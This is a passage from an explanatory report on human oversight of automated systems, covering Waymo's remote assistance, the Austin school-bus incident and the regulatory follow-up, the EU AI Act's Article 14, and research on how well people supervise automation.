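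Remote assistants and remote drivers may work at similar desks, but a remote driver needs a continuous picture and a fast link in both directions. If the picture takes 150 milliseconds to arrive and the driver's command takes another 150 to return, a car at 35 mph travels 4.7 metres in that time, and a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres. Remote assistants don't have to react in a split second, but they usually come to the scene without having watched what led up to it, and they see it only through the vehicle's sensors.

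A supervisor of several ships or vehicles is supposed to notice trouble without waiting for a request. Waymo says its assistants do not do this and only answer requests from the car. A safety case for such a fleet therefore cannot rely on an assistant to catch a car that makes a mistake with high confidence, because that car may never send a request.

The clinician has more authority than most of the others but, as in the sepsis example, may lack up-to-date information or a senior colleague to consult. The maintainer's mistakes may stay hidden for days. A technician who replaces a bumper needs instructions that include calibrating the sensor behind it. The technician must also be able to keep the car in the depot if it fails the test, even when the fleet is short of cars.

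### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It was a clear, dry morning. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

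An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

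The assistant's answer was wrong, but the reason is not yet known. NTSB is still working to determine the probable cause of this and similar events, and its preliminary report does not cover what the assistant could see, how long the reply took, or whether other requests were waiting. These details matter because a poor image would call for a different remedy from a lack of time or a heavy workload. The question also had two parts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

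Remote assistants formally have authority only to advise, but in this event the car set off again after one word from the assistant in Michigan. The safety case therefore has to treat such advice as a control action that can go wrong in its own ways.

### The recall and the new federal investigation

The January event was one of a series. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can press for recalls, had opened an evaluation of how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, states that in certain circumstances a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo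 said it had completed on 17 November.

NHTSA is now investigating whether the remedy worked. It opened a new investigation, called a recall query, on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) adds that most of the incidents happened after the update. The agency also intends to determine what caused the incidents.

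Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, self-driving safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that Austin has cameras on its buses, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on people witnessing a violation.

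News reports also give a figure of 19 violations in Austin, but this is poor evidence about the remedy because the school district had already documented 19 by 24 November 2025, a week after the update. On that date, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether the company had stopped operating when pupils board and leave buses, as the district had requested. According to Koopman, Waymo refused the request. Koopman also estimates very roughly that Waymo's record on school buses was ten times worse than human drivers', though five other vehicles also passed the Austin bus that morning.

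A software update may not be enough to prevent a repeat of the January event. The car was right to stop at first, and it moved again only after a remote assistant had given it a wrong answer. If NTSB finds that the answer was decisive, the remedy will have to address the question, the picture on the assistant's screen, or how much weight the software gives to a single reply. Waymo could, for example, require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, though the car would then wait longer. Koopman, writing before the preliminary report, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. NTSB's recommendations will not be binding.

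### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and most of the others run or are developing passenger services. The replies are public in a single file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

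#### Intervention rates

None of the companies disclosed how often their assistants intervene, and several called the figure confidential. May Mobility added that companies measure it differently, so a comparison could be misleading. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its driving system, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers.

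A car that readily asks for help may be more cautious than one that seldom asks, so a high rate of requests is not in itself a sign of danger. But estimating the risk from wrong answers requires knowing how many answers remote assistants give. If, for illustration, each of 3,000 cars received one answer every half hour over a 12-hour day, assistants would give 72,000 answers daily, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about seven wrong ones. If the cars acted on only a tenth as many answers, there would be fewer than one wrong answer a day. Outsiders cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

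#### Latency

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. The senator's staff collected these one-way figures, in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, assistants in the Philippines | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | Not reported |
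| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, and concludes that each company is setting its own. This criticism is fair, but the table probably leaves out most of the delay. The senator had asked how long it takes a human to begin responding to a vehicle's request, and most of the figures cover only transmission. Waymo replied that the whole exchange, including the time an assistant needs to review the request and respond, takes "a matter of seconds". A difference of 100 milliseconds between Arizona and the Philippines is small compared with that, and even smaller compared with any time spent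 in a queue.

#### Licences and location

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one, and Waymo says it trains them in local road rules. The senator's staff found no other company that had assistants overseas or a substantial share of assistants without a US licence.

The assistant in the Austin event was in Michigan, so neither an overseas connection nor the policy on Philippine licences seems likely to explain the mistake. The staff ask whether that assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection contributed, which are reasonable questions for NTSB. Requiring every assistant to work in the United States might have other benefits, but it would not obviously have stopped this car from passing the bus.

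#### Remote driving at Tesla

Six of the companies say their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla allows it as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, an operator can take temporary control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is meant to let operators move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Operators can also nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

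A specially trained member of Waymo's event response team can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. This is close to remote driving, although Waymo does not classify it that way and says nobody has used it outside training. An operator who moves a car like this needs to know what is beside and behind it. The safety case needs evidence that they do, and evidence that they give good advice would not be enough.

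#### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that even if a remote assistant's view was out of date, the robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". The senator's staff replied that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances.

The vehicle can reject unsafe advice, but it is better able to do so for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path around a parked lorry, the car can check that path against its own sensors. Waymo describes a case in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, the car's software prompted the assistant to identify an object, presumably because it was not certain what the object was, so it had a weaker basis for rejecting the answer. The road ahead may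 also have been physically clear, while the bus's signals meant that children might step out. A claim that the vehicle rejects unsafe advice therefore needs separate evidence for suggested paths and for answers to questions like this one.

#### The companies' case

Together, the replies make a reasonable argument for the overall design. The vehicle drives itself throughout, so it does not need a person to prevent a collision. If the connection fails, it can pull over or stop. Aurora says its safety requirements include keeping a truck safe even when nobody answers its request. Motional reports that its assistance has not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss. Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, it had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

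Waymo also commissioned an independent audit in 2025. The auditor, TÜV SÜD, visited an assistance centre for several days and found that the company followed an industry code of good practice on remote assistance. As part of the audit, TÜV SÜD checked whether staff were assisting rather than driving.

The crash record is strong evidence about the service as a whole, including its assistants. It is weaker evidence about rare situations such as a stopped school bus, where a wrong answer may usually be harmless but could kill a child. The audit gives some confidence in Waymo's procedures but does not provide an error rate. There is also evidence from Motional that the need for help is changing. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests the software has become better at driving around them, though the falling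 share does not show how many requests remain.

When Senator Markey's office published the findings on 31 March 2026, he asked NHTSA to investigate and announced plans for a law covering latency, reporting, and remote assistants' location and qualifications. The reporting rules may be the most useful part for judging safety, if they cover how often assistants answer and how often they are wrong.

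### How many cars can one assistant support?

Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 cars sounds alarming if one imagines a person watching 43 screens, but the assistants answer requests one at a time. Their workload depends on how often each car asks and how long an answer takes:

share of time busy = cars per assistant × seconds per request ÷ seconds between requests from each car

Waymo has not published enough detail on how long requests take or how often cars make them, so the values used here for both are illustrative. If one assistant covers 43 cars and each request takes 20 seconds, handling one request from every car takes 860 seconds. The assistant is then busy about 48% of the time if each car makes a request every 30 minutes, and about 96% if each makes one every 15 minutes.

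An assistant who is busy 96% of the time might seem merely efficient. The trouble is that requests do not arrive at even intervals. Several may come at once, followed by a quiet minute, and the assistant cannot use that quiet minute in advance. A backlog can shrink only when the assistant has time to spare, and near full use there is almost none. For one assistant with random requests and handling times that vary widely around their average, a standard formula gives:

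average wait = handling time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

| One request per car every | Share of time busy | Average wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 24% | 6 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 48% | 18 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 72% | 51 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 96% | About 7 minutes |

Doubling the requests from one every 30 minutes to one every 15 makes the wait more than 20 times as long.

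Real fleets do better than this because assistants share the work. Waymo sends each request to any available assistant with the right certification. If all 70 assistants on duty could answer every request, the average wait at the 15-minute rate would be only about four seconds, because they are unlikely to all be busy for long. But nearly 67 of the 70 would be busy on average, so if four took a break, the others could not keep up and the queue would keep growing. Members of the event response team may also be busy with a collision.

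Pooling offers less protection when many cars need help for the same reason. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and 600 cars sent requests at once, the last cars would wait more than two and a half minutes, even with all 70 assistants free. Cars that have stopped somewhere safe can wait that long, but waiting is less safe when a car is blocking a junction that an ambulance needs.

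The ratio may also be out of date, since Waymo gave its figures in February 2026. St-Pierre reports that the 2,895 vehicles in NHTSA's November query are nearly three-quarters of those the company owns, which implies the fleet has grown from 3,000 to about 3,900. With the same 70 assistants, there would be one for every 56 cars. Waymo may well have hired more assistants, or reduced the requests per mile, as it said it expected to do.

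Some companies describe how they manage their remote assistants' workload. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more staff, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. The last option is especially valuable because it reduces demand when the company cannot find more staff. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

Averages also don't show how the work affects the assistant's attention. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility gives a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its assistants' performance by correctness and handling time. Both measures are sensible, but they can conflict. An assistant with a queue of waiting cars and a target for handling time has a reason not to look twice at a yellow vehicle on the far side of a road. No evidence shows that this happened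 in Austin. A deployer that logs every interaction, as Waymo said in its reply that it does, could check whether this happens in general by comparing error rates in quiet and busy periods.

### Passengers who do not act as the design assumes

A robotaxi service relies on its passengers to wake up, get out and close the door. Designers may be tempted to leave passengers out of the analysis because they have no driving task.

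Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many trips Waymo provided in the city, but it was high enough that police and firefighters started calling the incidents "sleepers".

A passenger in Los Angeles fell asleep on a six-minute ride home from a party. A remote assistant spoke through the car's speakers several times, got no response and called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. The passenger was fine, but an assistant looking through an interior camera may not be able to tell deep sleep from an overdose or a stroke, and emergency crews have to assume the worst.

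A taxi driver would have turned round and shaken the passenger awake. Automating the official task also removes an unofficial one, as with the nurse who checks an infusion pump. The work then passes to a remote assistant, who has less information and cannot touch anyone, and to a fire crew that the company does not employ. This also affects staffing, because an assistant who spends ten minutes trying to wake someone could have answered 30 requests of 20 seconds each.

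Passengers also spill drinks, fall ill and leave doors open. Carlson and Lung report that companies have had to pay nearby gig workers to close the doors. Other passengers misbehave, and *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from a driverless taxi. Waymo disabled the car and alerted the police.

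The company sometimes needs to know what is happening inside the car, and passengers may reasonably resent this. Motional's remote assistants have no access to interior cameras or cabin audio. This protects privacy, but somebody else must then be able to find out whether a silent passenger is asleep or unconscious.

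## Human oversight as a safeguard

Safety drivers, and to some extent physicians who read a recommender's advice, are there to catch a system's mistakes. Their work is a form of human oversight, in which people are assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Laws and company policies often require oversight without specifying what it involves or what the people doing it need to succeed.

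### The definition, part by part

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight, drawing on a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and other fields. The definition's main terms are "deliberate", "distributed", "monitor", "intervene" and "effectiveness".

An organisation must deliberately assign oversight to someone, train them for it and fit the role into its structure. If a passenger sees that a driverless taxi is heading into floodwater and presses the stop button, that is useful, but it isn't oversight, and a safety case cannot rely on it.

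Human oversight is often shared between people because one person rarely sees enough to do it alone. A clinician may check single outputs while a developer studies months of results. Each person then needs a clear task. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Without a benchmark, a person watching a screen of risk scores cannot tell an unusual day from a fault. Intervening can mean stopping the system, correcting one output, passing a decision to someone more senior, or retraining the model.

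Oversight is effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. This is the most demanding part of the definition, since a hospital could produce a rota, a dashboard and training certificates without showing that any patient is safer.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards of effectiveness, each harder to meet than the one before:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. A fallback user who responds to a takeover request meets this standard.
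- **Error detection:** the person recognises that the system's behaviour is inadequate and decides whether to override it, often without any alarm. This is possible only if the error is detectable, the person is able to detect it and a remedy is available.
- **Synergy:** the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would separately.

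A person who corrects a system's mistakes can still make its results worse. Suppose a tool misreads 20 scans in 1,000. A radiologist corrects 15 of these errors but overturns 25 correct readings, leaving 30 wrong instead of 20. A safety case should therefore specify whether it relies on the person to respond to alerts, notice errors without an alert, or improve overall accuracy. Evidence that drivers take the wheel when a signal sounds does not show that they would notice a mistake that triggers no signal.

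### Who oversees a head scan

Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch that work and intervene in it. Their example is a tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage.

The task layer contains the tool, the radiologists or emergency clinicians who interpret the images, the clinical protocols and the computer system that stores the scans. The risks include missed bleeds, late diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a gradual change in the model's performance), and software that records diagnoses for audit. It also includes the time these people have for the work and the channels they use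 to communicate.

The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. A radiologist works in the task layer when using the tool to reach a diagnosis, and in the oversight layer when overriding a wrong output and reporting it. Hospitals may find this arrangement cheap and convenient, but it can create a conflict between the roles, because a radiologist with 40 scans waiting has a reason to accept the tool's reading and move on.

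Oversight also works at different speeds, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three kinds:

| Kind of oversight | Person in the hospital example | What the person examines | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | One patient's scan and the AI-generated report | Correct the report before anyone acts on it |
| Systemic | System designer | Results from many patients | Retrain or redesign the tool, or change the work around it |
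| Compliance | Compliance officer | Patient reports, checked against regulations and contracts | Require the developer to retrain the model |

Only real-time oversight can help the patient who is in the scanner now, but it is poorly suited to detecting slow changes. If a new scanner caused the tool to miss 8% of small bleeds instead of 4%, an individual radiologist would probably not notice from a week's cases, but someone reviewing a few months of combined results might. The radiologist's reports of odd cases can prompt that review. The hospital may then restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it and notify the vendor.

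The same division applies to the school-bus events. A remote assistant who responds to a query from a car provides real-time oversight. An engineer who compares error rates in busy and quiet periods would be doing systemic oversight, and the federal regulator's recall query resembles compliance oversight from outside the company. A safety case that mentions only the remote assistant omits the people most likely to notice a recurring fault.

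### Four conditions for the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer and argue that this person is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Each case in the table lacks one condition and meets the other three. The first and third cases are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | A case in which only this is missing |
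|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the system or its effects | A radiologist sees at once that the tool has wrongly cleared a scan, but corrections go to an inbox that nobody reads before morning |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and about what would help | The physician in the sepsis example raises a dose without knowing that the readings behind the advice are 50 minutes old |
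| Self-control | The person can choose any available action and carry it out | A ship supervisor at the end of a double shift has read the collision warning and knows the right command, but is too exhausted to follow through |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard to other interests | A racist who oversees a university admissions system deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour |

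Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an intervention that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or the inbox in the table. However, the overseer doesn't need perfect knowledge or ideal choices. Halting a production line is a real option, even though it may be expensive and unpopular.

The conditions often fail together in practice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it. They treat this as a failure of self-control, but a person whose mind has wandered will soon lack information too. An investigator might therefore struggle to tell which condition failed first.

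These conditions complement Gaube and colleagues' definition. Harm matters most, but it may take years of operation to measure, while an assessor can check permissions, screens and shift lengths before deployment. The four conditions are weak in that they rely on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues consider this vagueness useful because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. A safety case has to settle that question with specific requirements, for instance that the overseer must see the age of every reading.

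### Oversight, accountability, presence and control

Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, does not amount to oversight. A hospital can hold a physician accountable for every dose without giving that physician the information to choose one well. Accountability may still help, since people who expect to explain themselves have a reason to pay attention. But as Sterz and colleagues point out, it can also discourage intervention. If physicians must file a report whenever they override the tool's advice but not when they follow it, some will probably follow advice they doubt.

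Presence is weaker still, as the Tempe crash showed.

The term "meaningful human control" comes mainly from the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that a system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and its outcomes can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. That person may be a designer who finished working on the system years earlier.

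Meaningful human control is a relation between people and a system, whereas oversight is a job that somebody does. A slow parcel robot might be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, because its designers understood the corridor and limited what it could do there. Conversely, a tool might lack such control even though a clinician reviews every output, because nobody in the hospital or the company properly understands it. Writers don't always distinguish the terms, and Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" oversight as a synonym for "effective" oversight.

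### "A person can always step in"

Many people reason that a system is safe because someone can intervene. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. When the system goes wrong, the person notices.
2. The person understands what is wrong and what would help.
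3. There is enough time to act.
4. The person has the power to change the outcome.
5. The person chooses well.

The conclusion is that the system's failures will not lead to serious harm. There are good reasons to doubt each of the five premises, although all of them may be true for some systems.

#### Noticing

People are badly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A system that rarely fails also gives them a sensible reason to attend to something else, so better technology can make attentive oversight less likely. Even an attentive overseer can miss problems that don't show in any single case. If a hiring tool ranks women slightly too low, for example, an overseer could read each application carefully and never find a ranking that was clearly wrong.

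Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select which outputs a person reviews, so that the person concentrates on the doubtful ones. This may help a great deal, but the safety case then depends on the selection software, which will also miss some doubtful outputs.

#### Understanding

An overseer may see an output without knowing why the system produced it. Developers often respond by adding explanations, but Gaube and colleagues warn that these do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

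The output can also distort the person's judgement. A judge who sees that software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend may notice mainly the facts that fit the rating. One remedy is to show the output only after the judge has reached a provisional view. According to Sterz and colleagues, forcing people to think about a case first seems to reduce this effect somewhat, although people like such systems less.

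#### Time

The person overseeing the system must notice a problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. In Tempe, the operator had a few seconds at most. Clinicians usually have longer, though perhaps not when they are responsible for a whole unit.

Software agents pose a different form of this problem because they can take many steps without waiting for anyone, and several agents may interact in ways that are hard to follow. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, so developers may need to build in guardrails before deployment.

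#### Power

A person may have a working control but lack the authority to use it, or may know that using it will count against them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Technical design can also limit what a person can do, as with remote assistants who can only answer a car's requests.

Even a successful intervention may not prevent the harm, for instance if it stops a robotaxi on streetcar tracks.

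#### Choosing well

Human intervention can introduce errors and biases of its own. Organisations often buy an AI system because it makes better decisions than their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to correct it. This can be reasonable, since a radiologist who is less accurate overall might still recognise a particular type of mistake the tool makes. But the organisation needs evidence that its staff can recognise such mistakes.

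All five premises must hold on the same occasion, and one cause can undermine several of them. A staff shortage at night leaves the physician with less attention, less time and nobody to consult. An assessor who tested each premise separately, on a well-staffed afternoon, would overestimate how well oversight works. The argument is much stronger if its author states which failures the person is supposed to catch and provides evidence for every premise under the worst staffing the deployer allows. If a premise cannot hold, as when a fault leaves half a second to respond, the developer has to remove the hazard in another way.

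### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green takes these doubts further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which analyses 41 policy documents from around the world. Such policies allow a government agency to use an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that the evidence suggests people often cannot provide the required oversight, so the algorithm's flaws remain. In his view, the policy still makes the algorithm look acceptable, so agencies can adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to be checking.

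Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues call it mixed and cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors. They also describe a design in which the system proposes a set of answers, calculated to include the right one with a chosen probability. The system goes ahead if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. This combination was more accurate on certain tasks, which suggests that oversight can work when the design gives people a decision they are good at.

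Defenders of oversight rules could also say that without them some developers would provide no means of intervention, which would not make a flawed system safer. This is a fair point, but Green objects mainly to relying on oversight that nobody has shown to work. Gaube and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about oversight, also acknowledge that it can become symbolic and create an illusion of control.

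The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Green wants evidence that human oversight works before a system is deployed, while simply mandating oversight means assuming that it will help. Green's position is more convincing for systems that could injure people, and it is also ordinary engineering practice. A safety case that relies on a pressure valve needs evidence that the valve opens, even if a regulation requires the valve.

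### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most prominent oversight mandate is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, mainly those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products.

#### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* is primarily a rule about design. It requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

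The system must also reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

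For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, an extra rule requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses may be exempt.

Most items on this list correspond to two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access, and the ability to override or stop the system provides causal power. The requirement of a "safe state" is especially useful because a stop button that leaves a car on railway tracks would not meet it.

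Article 14 gives less attention to the overseer's self-control and intentions. It calls for the overseer to be aware of automation bias, but a tired physician may know about it and still accept the system's recommendation. It also does not mention productivity targets, which might make an overseer unwilling to intervene. The Act leaves some of this to separate duties on deployers, and a developer has little control over a hospital's rota. Even so, a system could have every feature listed in Article 14 and still be poorly overseen in use.

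The Act at least partly addresses Green's worry about legitimacy. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft confirms that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. A developer therefore cannot avoid the other requirements by adding a person who approves each decision.

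#### When it applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Article 14. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

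A sepsis recommender would probably fall under the 2028 date, because medical devices are among the regulated products. But its obligations may shrink, because the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allow the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

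Article 14 does not apply directly to vehicles, including driverless cars, or to aircraft and marine equipment. The EU intends to add corresponding requirements to the laws for those sectors "in due course", so a European robotaxi company will have to look for its oversight duties in vehicle legislation.

Technical standards would normally define what counts as good enough. By October 2026, only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. A developer preparing for 2027 therefore knows that the overseer must be able to interpret the output, but no official standard specifies how reliably the overseer must do so.

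### When blame falls on the wrong person

In Sterz and colleagues' account, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight is this responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person who had no real chance of preventing an accident was therefore not responsible for preventing it, even if that was part of their job description.

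Organisations, courts and the public may blame a human operator for a failure even when the operator had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the automation had given them confusing information or left them with a situation they were poorly prepared to handle.

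The Tempe crash is a less clear example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which was testing the car, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a working brake and could have watched the road, so some blame seems justified. But Uber had designed a job that required long periods of attention to a car that usually drove itself, and it had made one person's attention the main protection against unfinished software.

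The case also shows a problem with Sterz and colleagues' formula. Taken literally, it might excuse the driver, who did not know about the pedestrian in the final seconds and so lacked epistemic access. Most people would say the driver was responsible for not knowing. The formula must therefore also cover earlier choices, including the driver's decision to look at a phone and the company's decision to rely on a single driver.

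Clinicians face a related legal problem. Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues argue in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the usual arrangement, where the AI recommends and the clinician decides, reduces the clinician to a check on the machine while leaving them legally answerable for the result. The clinician may understand little about how the system reached its recommendation and have little practical control over it. But because the final decision is formally theirs, they tend to bear liability that might otherwise have fallen on the developer or the hospital.

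A recommender proposes the decision itself, whereas a laboratory result is one piece of information for the physician to weigh. This difference weakens the reasonable objection that physicians already act on laboratory results without knowing how the analyser works, and few people think this is unfair to them. The comparison would be closer if the recommender showed the likely effect of several doses and left the choice open. That might also make better use of the physician's knowledge of the patient, though it would take more time.

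Misplaced blame is unfair to the individual and can leave the hazard in place. If a hospital disciplines the physician who acted on the 50-minute-old chart, the next physician will still see a recommendation with no time on it. Investigators who applied the four conditions would ask who could have known that the record was late and who had the power to change the screen, and in most hospitals neither would be the physician on duty.

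## How well people supervise automated systems

Whether it is fair to blame a physician for missing a machine's mistake depends partly on how often a capable physician would catch it. Psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of task since the 1940s, first with radar operators and pilots, and more recently with drivers, clinicians and software developers.

### The ironies of automation

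*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, often an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest tasks. The operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. This requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that kept the operator's skill fresh.

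Bainbridge also explains why people struggle to check a system that outperforms them. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Operators also need time to understand what is going on. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A remote assistant who receives a query about a school bus has no such time to prepare.

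Two of Bainbridge's recommendations are especially useful for safety cases. If a failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can act in time. Bainbridge's paper relies mainly on industrial experience and other people's experiments, and contains few measurements of its own.

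### Five kinds of failure

An investigator might describe any of the failures in this table as "the operator wasn't paying attention", but they have different causes.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | A person who is trying to watch detects less as time passes | A safety driver reacts late in the third uneventful hour of a test |
| Complacency | A person checks too little because the system has seemed reliable | After months of good advice, a physician stops comparing suggested doses with the bedside monitor |
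| Automation bias | A person follows the output against other evidence | A physician sees that the patient's pressure is low but withholds the drug, as suggested |
| Loss of situation awareness | A person no longer knows what is happening, what it means or what comes next | A fallback user looks up and does not know about the motorcycle in the next lane |
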